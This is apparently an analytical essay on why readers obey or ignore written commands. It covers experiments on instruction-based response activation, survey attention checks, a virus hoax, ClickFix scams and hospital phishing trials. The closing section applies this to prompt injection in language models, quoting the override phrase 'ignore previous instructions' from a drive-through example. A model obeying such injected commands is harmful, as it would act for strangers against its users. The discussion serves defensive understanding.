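Gilbert's reasons for expecting provisional acceptance don't support a similar theory for commands, in which understanding an instruction includes starting to intend it, and refusing comes later and takes effort. He thinks provisional acceptance may have developed from perception, where it is safer to believe in a charging rhinoceros before questioning whether it is there. He also notes that tagging only the fiction saves work mainly because most of the books are nonfiction. Similarly, believing by default saves effort because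 most of what people hear is probably true. But most of the commands people read are not for them, such as orders in novels and instructions for products they don't own, so it takes less effort to do nothing by default.

A false statement can still lead to obedience indirectly. Suppose an accounts clerk gets an invoice attached to an email that says, "Please pay this today. Your manager has approved it." The manager has never heard of the invoice. The clerk wouldn't pay an invoice just because a stranger told her to, but she does pay the ones her manager approves, so if she believes the second sentence, she has a reason to do what the first one asks.

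Suppose a ten-minute phone call interrupts her just as she finishes reading. If the Cartesian view is right, she hasn't yet judged the claim when she comes back, so she should notice that she doesn't know whether her manager approved the payment, and look into it. If the Spinozan view is right, the approval is already in her memory, where it looks the same as approvals she has checked. She pays, believing that she is following her manager's instructions and not a stranger's, and if anyone asks later, she will sincerely say that her manager approved it.

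The clerk is worse off than the people in the experiments in one respect. The experimenters told them which statements were false, and they had to remember this, but nobody has told the clerk which claims are false. Even if the phone never rings and the Cartesian view is right, she may consider the claim, find it ordinary and accept it. She would then have made a mistake about whom to trust, which can be explained without provisional acceptance.

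The two views predict different outcomes only if she has some reason for doubt and the phone call stops her from using it. If she has just noticed that the sender's address looks odd, for example, she is in much the same position as the student who sees the word "false" and hears a tone three-quarters of a second later. After the call, she may remember the claim but not the doubt. In the Hopi experiment, interruptions raised the share of false statements that people remembered as true from about a fifth to a third. The increase could be very different for clerks handling invoices, but even a much smaller one would matter to a company that pays thousands of invoices.

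The effect also depends on what the email claims. If the clerk knows that her manager is on a two-week trek without a phone, Richter's results suggest that she will probably reject the claim at once, even when busy, as long as she thinks of the trek. If the claim is implausible, the result from Vorms and colleagues suggests that a distraction might even help her, by leaving her with the impression that it was false. But "Your manager has approved it" is usually plausible, because managers approve invoices all the time, and the clerk usually isn't in the room when they do, so she has no knowledge to check the claim against. It also doesn't threaten any of her beliefs, so by Porot and Mandelbaum's account she is unlikely to be on her guard.

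The clerk could believe the email's claim and still not act on it. In the warning-label thesis described earlier, some people failed to follow an instruction that they had read and could recall in full. A phone call could also make the clerk forget the invoice, so distraction may make her more likely to believe the email but less likely to do what it says. The crime-report experiment couldn't detect a failure to act, because the researchers asked every participant to sentence the criminal. It shows that a false claim can change a decision that people are already making, as in the best results on iced tea and playing cards.

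A rule that the clerk must ring her manager before paying a new supplier would let her employer protect her whichever view is right, because it doesn't depend on how well she remembers her doubts.

If the email had said only "Please pay this today", provisional acceptance would give no reason to expect a distracted clerk to pay. Any tendency to pay would have to come from the instruction itself. Psychologists have looked for that kind of tendency by timing how people respond to instructions they have just read.

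## Does reading an instruction start the action?

People name the colour of green ink more slowly, and make more mistakes, when the printed word is RED than when it is GREEN. This is the Stroop effect. With a word unrelated to the colours, such as TABLE, their speed falls in between, according to *On the Assimilation of Instructions*, so a matching word helps and a conflicting one interferes. People can't simply choose not to read the words, even though they would do better on the conflicting ones if they didn't.

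A translator who reads "Burn this after reading" understands the verb before she can decide what to do about it. Similarly, people doing the Stroop task, who must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, can't help reading the word. It slows them down, but they usually still name the right colour.

Reading a command might start an action that the reader then has to hold back. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called instruction-based response activation, in which people tend to start a response because of an instruction they have just read, before they have practiced it.

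### A rule for later

Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer (2012), in *Instruction-based task-rule congruency effects*, measured this tendency in students at Ghent University. A student reads a rule on a screen, such as "if N, press left; if P, press right". Before applying it, she does another task with the same letters and keys. She presses left if a letter is upright and right if it is italic, whichever letter it is. After 4, 8 or 16 of these letters, one green letter appears, and she applies the rule to it. She can't predict when it will come, so she has to stay ready. She then gets a new rule with new symbols.

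| Letter on the screen | Correct key in the font task | Key under the rule for later | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright N | Left | Left | Match |
| Italic N | Right | Left | Conflict |
| Upright P | Left | Right | Conflict |
| Italic P | Right | Right | Match |

The rule is irrelevant during the font task, and participants have never used it. If it did not yet influence their responses, they would be equally fast whether or not it conflicted with the font task. In the first experiment, 52 students took an average of 726 milliseconds (ms) when the rule matched the font task and 750 ms when it conflicted. Their error rate rose from 4 to 7 percent.

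The delay was 18 ms when students used the same keys for both tasks, 32 ms when they used different keys, and 20 ms when they did the font task by saying "left" or "right" aloud. A rule about pressing keys therefore slowed people's speech, although it didn't lead to more spoken errors. The students seem to have prepared the idea of "left" more than a particular finger movement.

A simpler design gives a larger effect. Participants read a rule linking two new symbols to two keys, but before applying it they press one fixed key to get through a few screens, whatever the screens show. In *Are the automatic effects of instructions modulated by instructed, context-specific strategic control?*, Longman, Pfeuffer and Kiesel (2025) tested 60 people online with this design. On the first screen after the rule, people took 553 ms to press the key if the rule linked the symbol to that key, and 658 ms,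 or 105 ms longer, if it linked the symbol to the other one. Even so, their first keypress was wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

The figure may be larger partly because it comes only from the first screen, while the font experiments' figures are averages over every letter in a run. *Powerful Instructions* (Meiran, Liefooghe and De Houwer, 2017) reports that the effect in this design is always largest on the first screen. That screen is also the best evidence that reading the rule is enough, since people haven't had time to practise it.

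A rule can clearly interfere with another task even when people know it doesn't apply yet. It may also interfere when they know it doesn't apply in a certain place. Longman and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Braem and colleagues, who told participants to apply the rule only when the symbol appeared on one side of the screen's centre, either above or below it. The participants did so, but during the font task the rule interfered about as much when the symbol was in the wrong place as when it was in the right one.

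Recordings of brain activity show that the preparation can reach the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Researchers can tell which hand a person is preparing to move by comparing electrical activity on the two sides of the brain. In one study that Meiran and colleagues describe, participants had to keep still when the symbols first appeared, but the symbols still activated the motor cortex for the hand that the rule linked them to.

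The size of the delay doesn't measure how seriously someone takes an instruction. The delay is smaller in young adults than in children, and among young adults it is smaller in those who think faster and are better prepared to apply the rule.

### Remembering a rule without meaning to use it

All these participants intended to follow the rule a few seconds later. The translator doesn't intend to burn anything, though she has to remember the sentence long enough to write it in English. In their second experiment, Liefooghe and colleagues put people in a similar position.

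In one experiment, 72 students received the same kind of rule and the same font task. Eighteen expected to apply the rule afterwards. The other 54 only had to remember it, and knew they would have to either recognise or recite it.

| What the students had to do with the rule | Delay when it conflicted with the font task |
| --- | --- |
| Apply it | 23 ms |
| Recognise it on the screen | −11 ms |
| Recognise it when the experimenter read it out | −14 ms |
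| Recite it | −1 ms |

A minus sign means people were slightly faster when the rule conflicted, but none of the three negative figures differs reliably from zero. The conflict raised the error rate from 2 percent to 5 percent among the students who expected to apply the rule, and did not change it among the others.

The groups are small, but the results are fairly clear. The 54 students who only had to remember the rule were on average 9 ms faster when it conflicted, with a standard error of about 6 ms, so a true delay of more than about 3 ms is unlikely. The gap between them and the students who expected to apply the rule is about 32 ms, or 2.7 times its standard error, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

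The people who had to recite the rule did pay attention to it. They studied it for eight seconds on average, twice as long as those who had to apply it, and later got it right about 90 percent of the time.

Other experiments support this. According to *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice*, the effect is typically missing when people only plan to memorise a rule, or when the experimenters cancel the later task so often that preparing isn't worthwhile. In one study it disappeared when a second task kept people busy. By contrast, provisional acceptance predicts that distraction makes readers more likely to be misled by false statements. In an unpublished experiment, Liefooghe and colleagues also found no effect when they gave people four rules to apply instead of two.

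Some later evidence goes against this. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* notes that researchers have questioned whether the effect requires an intention to carry out the rule. *Automatic effects of instructions do not require the intention to execute these instructions*, a 2018 paper by Liefooghe and De Houwer, reported that people who only had to recognise the rules later could also show the effect. Meiran and colleagues mention another study in which merely watching a symbol paired with a response may have been enough to produce it.

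So a rule may have some effect on people who don't mean to use it. But a delay in such people needn't be the start of obedience. Someone silently repeating "N, left" may be slow to press right for an N because the words "left" and "right" clash, as words do in the Stroop task, without any urge to press left. Liefooghe and colleagues considered this explanation for their first experiment and ran the second to rule it out. If the effect sometimes appears in people who are only remembering the rule, the explanation becomes plausible again, at least for those people.

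### Passing an instruction on

The translator's job is to convey a command to someone else, and Van der Biest, Pedinoff and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same task in *Instructing somebody else to act*. They tested people in pairs. One of them, the instructor, heard a rule such as "cat, left; dog, right" through headphones and repeated it aloud to her partner. The instructor, who never had to use the rule herself, then did the font task while her partner waited to use it.

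In the first experiment, with 48 pairs, instructors took 565 ms when the rule matched the font task and 570 ms when it conflicted. It made no difference whether the partner had to apply the rule or only remember it. In the second experiment the times were 615 and 621 ms, a gap that could easily be chance, although the instructors again made slightly more errors when the rule conflicted. In the third experiment, people either instructed a partner or repeated the rule aloud in an empty room, and there was no reliable effect in either case.

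Van der Biest and colleagues then combined the data from all the instructors whose partners had to apply the rule. The times were 607 and 611 ms, and errors rose from 4 to 5 percent. The researchers planned this analysis only after the third experiment failed, but the difference in errors is large enough to be fairly convincing.

People who pass on an instruction may therefore prepare very slightly to follow it. The 4 ms delay is about a sixth of the delay Liefooghe and colleagues found in people who were going to apply the rule themselves. Unlike a translator, the instructors also had a reason to care about the rule, because the best pairs won a prize and a pair could do well only if the partner followed the rule correctly.

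### Commands that nobody has to deal with

Readers often come across commands that they don't need to apply, remember or pass on. *Stopping at a red light* describes experiments by Verbruggen and Logan that used the words STOP and GO as such commands. Participants had to respond quickly to a shape, but hold back if a stop signal followed. The shape contained one of the two words, which was irrelevant to the task. When no stop signal came, participants responded more slowly if the shape contained STOP than if it contained GO. But when the signal did come, seeing STOP didn't make them hold back any faster.

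In a further experiment, the stop signal was a word, and participants had to stop whichever word appeared. They took longer to stop when the word was GO than when it was neutral, but they were no faster with STOP than with the neutral word. If reading "stop" started the process of stopping, they should have been faster with STOP. Apparently, a word that contradicts what people are doing can interfere with it, as in the Stroop task, even though a word that commands it doesn't help.

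Parris, Bate and colleagues (2012), in *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task*, showed people words such as "fast", "quick" and "hurry" during the Stroop task. These words reduced the Stroop effect considerably. People became faster at naming the ink color when it conflicted with the word, but slower when it matched or when the word was neutral. Someone obeying "hurry" would presumably have been faster in all three cases. Parris and colleagues think the words helped people keep in mind their existing goal of responding quickly.

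In *To move or not to move* (2010), Tomasino, Weiss and Fink scanned the brains of 19 people as they read phrases such as "Do grasp" and "Don't write" and decided whether the verbs were real words. The motor areas were less active when the phrase told the reader not to do something. So these areas seem to respond to what a command says, even when the reader has no reason to carry it out. But the study compared positive commands with negative ones, so it doesn't show that "Do grasp" affects the motor areas more than a description of grasping would.

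The behavioural evidence that understanding a sentence involves preparing to move used to look stronger. In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People had trouble when the movement went the opposite way from the action in the sentence, such as when they had to pull a hand back to approve "Close the drawer". This is called the action-sentence compatibility effect, and for years researchers cited it as a sign that readers simulate the actions they read about. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022) then reported a joint test of one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Kaschak had helped to discover the effect, so the failure is harder to blame on hostile researchers. The joint study used sentences like "Art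 gave you the pen", so a large test with commands might still find an effect, but there is now less reason to expect one.

### A request not to read

An explicit request can affect people more than a word they happen to read, if they agree to it. It can even weaken the Stroop effect, at least in some people. Several laboratories have found that highly suggestible people do better at the Stroop task after a hypnotist suggests that the words will look like meaningless foreign characters. The hypnotist usually makes the suggestion during hypnosis, and it takes effect later, at a cue such as a clap. Psychologists call the result word blindness. It seemed to require hypnosis.

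Palfi, Parris and colleagues, in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, added a comparison that earlier studies lacked. The same highly suggestible people did the Stroop task under three conditions: when they had received the suggestion, when they were simply asked to imagine that the words were meaningless characters, and when they were asked not to imagine this. The request to imagine reduced the interference from the words as much as the suggestion did. A pilot experiment with 33 students had pointed to a difference between the two, but the main experiment gave evidence that there was none.

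The hypnotic suggestion was no more effective than the request, but participants experienced the two differently. They mostly felt that they were imagining the meaningless characters when they followed the request, and seeing them when they responded to the suggestion. They also felt more in control with the request.

Most people probably can't do this as well. In earlier studies, the suggestion didn't help people who weren't very suggestible. But the experiment shows that the effect of an instruction depends heavily on whether a person takes it as something to do. The words in the Stroop task were in front of the participants the whole time, and accepting a request made those words less disruptive.

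### From a prepared finger to a burned letter

An instruction that someone has read but never used can sometimes produce the action at the wrong moment, so not all of these effects are just preparation. When students in the first font experiment used the same keys for both tasks, conflict with the rule raised their errors from 3 to 7 percent. Each of those errors was a completed action, because the student pressed the wrong key.

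But the experiments made it very easy for an instruction to start the action. The action was a single key press, the students' fingers were already on the keys, and they were trying to respond in under a second. More importantly, the rule came from the experimenter, and the students had agreed to follow it. Their mistake was about when to follow it, not whose instructions to follow. None of these experiments tested a rule from a stranger with no authority to give one.

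The clerk who pays invoices could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose her manager has told her to press "Approve" for the next invoice from a certain supplier, but only after a phone call to confirm the amount. If the invoice appears while she is clicking through something else, she may press the button too early. She would be following her manager's instruction at the wrong time, and it would cost the company money. An email from a stranger that says "press Approve" is less likely to make her press the button, unless she has already decided to do what it says.

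Burning a letter is also much harder to do by accident. The translator would have to find matches, carry the letter to the fireplace and strike a light, and she would have time at each step to notice what she was doing. Even if conveying the command slows her by 4 ms when she reaches for her pen, she will still write the word "burn" in her translation.

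## Written instructions from strangers: survey checks, hoaxes and scam pages

The translator can ignore "Burn this after reading" because the writer meant it for someone else. But strangers also write instructions for anyone who reads them, and following some of these instructions would harm the reader. To judge how well people resist the harmful ones, we first need to know how often they miss a harmless instruction from someone they have agreed to help.

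### The question to leave blank

Some surveys hide an instruction in a paragraph to check whether people are reading. In one example, the paragraph sits above a list of sports, and respondents seem to be expected to tick the ones they play. A sentence inside the paragraph asks them to ignore the list and click on the title instead, to show that they have read the instructions. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced this kind of item in *Instructional manipulation checks*, and survey researchers now call such items attention checks. In the pen-and-paper version, people had to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page.

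| Who took the check | People | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford students interested in studying psychology, on paper | 336 | 17.5 percent |
| Other Stanford students and visiting high school students, on paper | 87 | 28.7 percent |
| Other Stanford students, on paper, with a supervisor present | 57 | 14.0 percent |
| New York University students, on a computer, check after two other questions | 213 | 46 percent |
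| New York University students, on a computer, check at the start | 144 | 35 percent |

Like the secretaries' memo, the check needs no comparison group, because nobody would do these things unprompted. More than half of every group therefore obeyed an odd embedded command. They had good reason to, since it came from the researchers whose survey they had agreed to fill in.

Other researchers have found less carelessness in psychology studies. Johnson (2005) reported a rate of 3.5 percent and Kam and Meyer (2015) reported 16.8 percent, though such rates depend a lot on how researchers detect carelessness.

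Oppenheimer and colleagues also tried a shorter check, two sentences long, that asked people to click on a little blue circle at the bottom of the screen and not on a scale running from "very rarely" to "very frequently". About 7 percent of more than 1,000 undergraduates clicked on the scale anyway, although it came with no question. The students had seen hundreds of scales like this one, and they responded to its familiar form. This is close to what Langer meant by mindlessness, and is better evidence for it than her copying machine study.

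Someone could also fail a check by reading the instruction and refusing to follow it. In the last study in the table, participants couldn't continue until they passed, and 35 of the 50 who had failed passed on the second try. They may not have read the instruction the first time, but some may have refused to follow it and then given in when they couldn't finish otherwise.

The other questions in the survey provide better evidence. One asked people how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. The soda came from a "fancy resort" in one version and a "run-down grocery store" in the other. In the study with 213 students, those who passed the check offered about a dollar more for the resort's soda, while those who failed offered no more for it. This difference between the groups could be chance, because the answers of those who failed varied so widely. But in the next study, the students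 who failed at first and then had to read the instructions offered $1.10 more for the resort's soda. The students who failed in the earlier study had probably missed the words "fancy resort", just as they missed the instruction.

If the sentence in the paragraph had asked for something harmful, a researcher who counted only how many people obeyed would conclude that nearly half the New York students had resisted. The researcher would mistake the hastiest readers for the most careful ones. Their haste would no longer protect them if the instruction appeared on a large button instead of in the paragraph.

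Checks can also make people pay more attention and reason more systematically afterwards, according to earlier research cited by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*. But their own study found that a check did not reduce the influence of surrounding questions on people's answers. Reminding people to read carefully seems to help with only some mistakes.

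### The teddy bear virus

In 2002 a great many people carefully read a stranger's instructions and followed them. A hoax email warned of a virus in a file called jdbgmgr.exe, which had a teddy bear as its icon. The email listed the steps for finding the file, deleting it and emptying the recycle bin, and told anyone who found the file to warn everyone in their address book.

The file was a normal part of Windows. According to Snopes, only people who wrote Java programs with one Microsoft product needed it, so most of those who deleted it lost nothing.

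Smagorinsky (2002) stopped one chain of these warnings with a message to an academic mailing list, *Re: FW: VIRUS ALERT*, which includes the earlier emails. At 10:10 on 22 May, an administrative assistant in a Philadelphia information technology office forwarded the warning from a colleague at Temple University, adding that the fix should take "all of 90 seconds". By 11:54, one recipient had followed the directions, found the file and forwarded the warning to about 75 addresses. Less than an hour later, one of those recipients had found the file on her computer and sent the warning on again, commenting that she had no doubt passed the virus around. Smagorinsky replied about 50 minutes after that. He had looked up the file on the website of Symantec, an antivirus company, which had first reported the hoax on 12 April.

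The two women who forwarded the warning had first checked the claim, and each explained what she had found. The check was worthless because the file was on healthy computers too.

The mistake is easy to see in terms of odds:

odds of a virus after finding the file = odds before × P(file is there if there is a virus) ÷ P(file is there if there is no virus)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that she has the virus, or odds of 1 to 19. If she believes that only one healthy computer in a hundred would contain such a file, finding it multiplies the odds by 100, to 100 to 19, or a probability of 84 percent. But nearly every healthy Windows computer had the file, so the true multiplier was about 1, and her estimate should have stayed at about 1 in 20.

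The story also explained away her possible reasons for doubt. Supposedly, her antivirus program had found nothing because it couldn't detect this virus, and her computer was working normally because the virus stayed inactive for 14 days before doing any damage. And the warning came from someone she knew, who really had found the file.

In *Memetic Mass Mailers*, published in *Virus Bulletin* that July, Lee (2002) argued that an effective hoax could be as damaging as a virus that mails itself to thousands of people, and asked whether security companies should classify hoaxes as malicious software. The comparison is apt because the readers did what the code of such a virus does, slightly damaging their own computers and sending out copies of the hoax.

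The hoax's success doesn't show that most people obeyed it, because nobody counted how many received the email and deleted it instead of the file. Figures from the security company Sophos only compare it with other hoaxes. The Register reported that it made up 22 percent of all virus hoaxes in Sophos's figures for November 2002. The next month it topped the company's list for the eighth time in a row, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Virus Hoaxes Still Fooling Computer Users*.

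A hoax email can spread even if few readers obey it. If everyone who forwards it sends it to 75 new people, it keeps growing as long as more than 1 in 75 recipients (about 1.3 percent) forwards it. The real threshold is somewhat higher because people's address books overlap. Still, an email could reach a large part of the world's offices even if more than nine in ten readers ignored it.

Smagorinsky told the mailing list that any message telling you to delete a program file is probably a hoax. This rule is useful because readers can apply it without judging who sent the message, which had become difficult even for warnings about the hoax. Symantec's notice mentioned reports of a fake Symantec email that offered information about the hoax and apparently tried to download something malicious.

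### A repair that the visitor carries out

Unlike the teddy bear email, which got people to remove a harmless program, a newer scam known as ClickFix gets them to run a harmful one. A web page shows what looks like an error message or a test to prove that the visitor is human. It asks her to run a command on her own computer, supposedly to fix the error or pass the test. If she does, the command loads a program that typically steals her passwords and other data.

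ClickFix is a form of social engineering, which means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving them about who is asking or why. The criminals need the visitor's help because her computer has defences against programs that install themselves, and because she can run commands on it that a web page can't. The Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025) explains that the scam gets round these defences by having her run the command herself.

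The visitor is in almost the opposite position to the translator, who understands her command perfectly but doesn't carry it out. The visitor probably can't read the command, because it is written in a computer language. She understands only the accompanying instruction to run it and carry on. She can still carry out the command because her computer interprets and runs it, whereas a translator who didn't know the verb could go no further.

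Microsoft's *Think before you Click(Fix)* (2025) reports that ClickFix campaigns were targeting thousands of devices a day. Microsoft had been helping customers deal with them since early 2024, and it attributes their success to people's habit of solving small technical problems themselves. The Center for Internet Security adds that people are used to completing tests that prove they are human. Both explanations are plausible. Fixing one's own computer is usually sensible, and neither explanation requires the visitor to be especially gullible.

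In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) found a version that deliberately crashes the visitor's browser, then offers the harmful command as the fix. This is more useful to a criminal than the teddy bear hoax of 2002, which gave the owner of a healthy computer only a story about a problem, because the visitor can see that her browser has stopped working.

ClickFix now accounts for a large share of computer break-ins. According to SC Media, Microsoft's annual report for 2025 ranked it as the most common way for attackers to get in. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that it made up 47 percent of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications. The next edition of Microsoft's report (Microsoft, 2026) still lists it among the techniques that work.

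The 47 percent is a share of attacks, however, not of visitors. If a million people see such a page and one in a thousand runs the command, the criminals get into a thousand computers, while 99.9 percent of visitors have refused or left. The figure could also rise because other kinds of attack became harder.

Counts of infected computers have a different problem, which is that they combine several methods of infection. ClickFix pages install Lumma Stealer, among other programs, and Microsoft (2025) lists the 20 countries where Lumma affected the most Windows computers between mid-March and mid-May 2025. The numbers add up to about 267,500. But criminals also spread Lumma through malicious advertisements and pirated software, so the total doesn't show how many owners followed a web page's instructions to run a command.

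### Ten emails to hospital staff

Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations run exercises in which they send their own staff fake phishing emails, with a link that leads to a lesson instead. Because the employer knows how many people received the email, researchers can work out what share of them fell for it.

In 2025 Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported one of the largest trials of this kind in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. It covered 19,789 full-time employees at UC San Diego Health, from surgeons to accountants, over eight months in 2023. Each employee got one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten, and the hospital set its filters to let them all through. It also divided the staff at random into five groups. People who clicked on the link saw some form of training in four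 of the groups and only an error page in the fifth.

| What the email seemed to be | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Human resources announcing a new vacation and sick-time policy | 30.8 percent |
| Human resources announcing a new dress code, with a warning about discipline | 27.7 percent |
| A speeding ticket, with a fine that would go up | 18.6 percent |
| Human resources asking staff to sign for a new evacuation plan | 10.3 percent |
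| A document to review, from what sounded like a financial company | 9.6 percent |
| A file to review urgently, from an unknown doctor | 9.2 percent |
| A shared document from a stranger | 9.0 percent |
| Human resources with links about enrolling for benefits | 7.6 percent |
| IT support warning of a stolen password that the user must reset | 1.9 percent |
| IT security announcing that it had suspended the user's account | 1.8 percent |

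The staff clicked on about 13 percent of the emails, but over the eight months 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. The clicks were spread across much of the staff rather than confined to a small group of careless people. If every employee had been equally likely to click on a given email, nearly two-thirds would have clicked at least once, which is not much higher than the real figure. Some people are clearly easier to fool than others, and one person clicked every time, but only 3.5 percent clicked four times or more.

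The 87 percent of emails that got no click are harder to interpret, because the percentages in the table are shares of everyone who received the email, including people who never opened it. As in the survey check, the results don't distinguish people who recognized the trick from people who didn't read the text, so a nurse who was too busy to check her inbox that day counts as a success.

### Training made little difference

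People in the training groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw the error page. The effect is probably real but small. The choice of email mattered about 17 times as much, since the click rates for the most and least effective emails in the table are 29 points apart. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that employees who had recently taken the required annual security course clicked less.

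One reason for the small effect is that the staff hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24 percent of them. Also, staff received training only after they had clicked on something, and more than 90 percent of them didn't click in the first month. So the trial shows that this way of training a workforce achieves little, though people who study the material may still learn from it.

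People who finished an interactive lesson, in which they had to answer questions about a sample email, later had 19 percent lower odds of clicking than people who got the same kind of lesson and didn't finish it. The lesson may have worked, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to be careful with links. Ho and colleagues think the lesson explains some of the difference, since people who finished a page of plain advice did no better than those who closed it. But finishing the plain page took only a click at the bottom, while the interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who finished it may have been more conscientious to begin with.

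Earlier trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and others in which, among 14,000 employees, those who received training did worse than those who received none. In a later trial, Lain's team found that training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for anyone who failed again. Training may be useful only as a reminder that somebody could be trying to trick you.

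### A click is not obedience

A click is weak evidence that someone obeyed an instruction. The email that got the most clicks contained hardly any instruction. It announced a new vacation policy, and people had to open the link to learn how much time off they would get. Some may have been suspicious and clicked to see where the link went. Clicking can be dangerous even for someone who only wants to read something, because some pages attack the visitor's computer as soon as they load.

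Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have differed if they had counted how many people went on to enter a password or run a file. Presumably fewer people would have done so than clicked. The ranking of the emails might also have changed. Someone who clicks on "reset your password" has already decided to reset it and will probably type it in, but someone who clicks on a vacation policy and is then asked for a password may wonder why.

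The same caution applies to claims that artificial intelligence makes scams far more persuasive. SC Media, citing Microsoft's 2025 report, says people clicked on 54 percent of AI-written phishing emails and 12 percent of ordinary ones. This large gap fits the hospital's finding that wording matters a great deal. But a stock template about vacation policy had a click rate of nearly 31 percent without AI, and these figures measure only clicks.

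The available evidence therefore doesn't show what share of readers will carry out a harmful instruction in full. Some people did so in the hoax and ClickFix cases, but there is no count of those who ignored the instruction. The hospital counted everyone but measured only the first and least committed step. The survey check has both a count and a completed action, but the action was clicking on a title, which is harmless.

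### What the successful texts have in common

Most of the texts that worked had a believable sender, described a problem and offered an easy next step, usually something readers did all the time, such as searching for a file or opening a link. Together, these made the harmful act look like a way for readers to get what they already wanted. People deleted the teddy bear file to protect their computers and forwarded the warning to protect their friends.

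Like the accounts clerk with the false invoice, the readers who fell for these scams got the facts wrong and then acted reasonably on what they believed. None of them had to be persuaded to act against their own interests, and the same was true in the experiments on iced tea and playing cards.

But many texts with a sender, a problem and an easy next step fail. The two emails from the hospital's supposed IT department had all three and got the fewest clicks, while the email about vacation policy mentioned no problem and got the most. The sender doesn't explain the difference either. The vacation email got four times as many clicks as the one about benefits, though both came from human resources. Emails from strangers sharing a document got about five times as many clicks as those from IT security.

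A better guide may be what the reader finds when she compares the story with what she can see or already knows.

| Text | Its story | What the reader could see or already knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teddy bear hoax | A virus is hiding in this file | The file was there |
| ClickFix, original version | You need to pass a test or fix an error | Websites often have tests and errors |
| ClickFix, crash version | Your browser needs repair | The browser had crashed |
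| Vacation email | The policy has changed | Employers do change their policies |
| Suspended account email | Your email account no longer works | The email had just arrived in it |

The email in the last row failed. Being able to check the claim can't be the whole explanation, because the email about the stolen password did just as badly, and readers couldn't check whether anyone had stolen it. Perhaps years of warnings have taught people to distrust anything that asks them to reset a password. That would fit Richter's finding that people easily reject false statements about subjects they know well. If so, the protection is rather narrow, since the same employees clicked freely on an email about a dress code.

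A defender of Langer would say that this account overestimates how much readers think. Many visitors to a ClickFix page may well have passed so many tests to prove they are human that they follow the instructions in the next one without comparing it with anything. The students who clicked on a scale with no question show that this can happen. The objection is less convincing for the hoax, because people who follow seven steps, look for a file, find it and write to their colleagues about it are thinking about what they are doing.

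The way the cases were chosen also weakens these comparisons. The hoax and ClickFix are famous because they worked, and thousands of similar texts must have failed without anyone describing them. The ten hospital emails include failures, but they differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered.

An employer could find out by sending eight versions of the same email, covering every combination of three features: a familiar sender, a problem that readers can see for themselves, and a next step that they often take. Ho and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 2,100 people per group. With 19,789 employees, the employer could send each version to nearly 2,500. It should also record who opened the email and who completed the request. Otherwise, nurses who were too busy to open the email or who clicked out of curiosity would again confuse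 the result.

Scammers keep impersonating senders that people trust. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise in phishing emails at the end of September 2026, and malicious messages that appeared to come from familiar business services. Readers can't be expected to spot them all. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a limited budget would do better to spend it on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the website it belongs to, than on training. A nurse might believe a fake email and click on the link, but her password manager wouldn't fill in her password because the page's address would be wrong.

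## The same problem in language models: can one stream be safe?

The evidence about people suggests an encouraging argument about language models:

1. People take in orders and everything else they read or hear through the same eyes and ears.
2. They seldom obey stray commands.
3. So a single-stream reader can be robust.

If this is right, prompt injection is a flaw in current models, not in the idea of putting a model's instructions and the text it reads in one stream. A good enough model would treat "forward these emails to me" the way the translator treats "Burn this after reading". The argument shows at most that such a model is possible, not how to build one.

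### At the drive-through window

In January 2026, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compared language models with people in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security. They imagined a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, but they said language models follow instructions like these.

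They think the worker is safer because she judges a request against several layers of context: what she sees and hears, who is asking, and what is appropriate in her job. If something feels wrong, she stops to think, and she can ask her boss. They think a model reduces these layers to similarities between pieces of text. It also tends to go ahead when it should ask, because its makers designed it to give answers and to please.

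The example convincingly supports the second premise, at least for crude commands, but it fits the first less well. The worker hears everyone through the same ears, but she can also tell where a voice is coming from, and a customer can't make his come from behind the counter.

The essay also describes a scam that worked on fast-food restaurants. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned them claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, convinced managers to strip-search employees, which is much worse than emptying a cash drawer. The managers had only his voice to go on, so his orders and his claim to authority reached them by the same route. Their position was closer to a language model's than the position of the worker at the window is. The essay doesn't say how many managers hung up, and the caller had more time and a better story than the customer. Still, the case suggests that the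 worker judges well partly because she can tell from the window that she is dealing with a customer.

The second premise also needs qualifying. People ignore most bare commands, but 27 of 40 secretaries returned a pointless memo, and more than half of a hospital's staff clicked on at least one fake email in eight months. One reader of the essay, who signed as Winter, reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that models will fall for scams because people fall for them and models imitate human language. That doesn't follow, because a model could learn to write like people without learning to trust the same strangers. But Winter is right that nobody has managed to teach people to be immune to scams.

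### What the letter cannot change

The translator remembers who gave her the letter and what he asked for, and she wants to be paid for a good translation. The letter's author could not change any of this. Is this a form of channel separation, with her orders kept separate from the letter?

To some extent it is. She took in her client's request through the same eyes and ears as the letter, but on a different occasion, when the letter's author wasn't there. This works less well than the telephone network's separate signalling channel, because the letter can still change what she believes about her client. The accounts clerk, who already wanted to pay whatever her manager had approved, had the same weakness.

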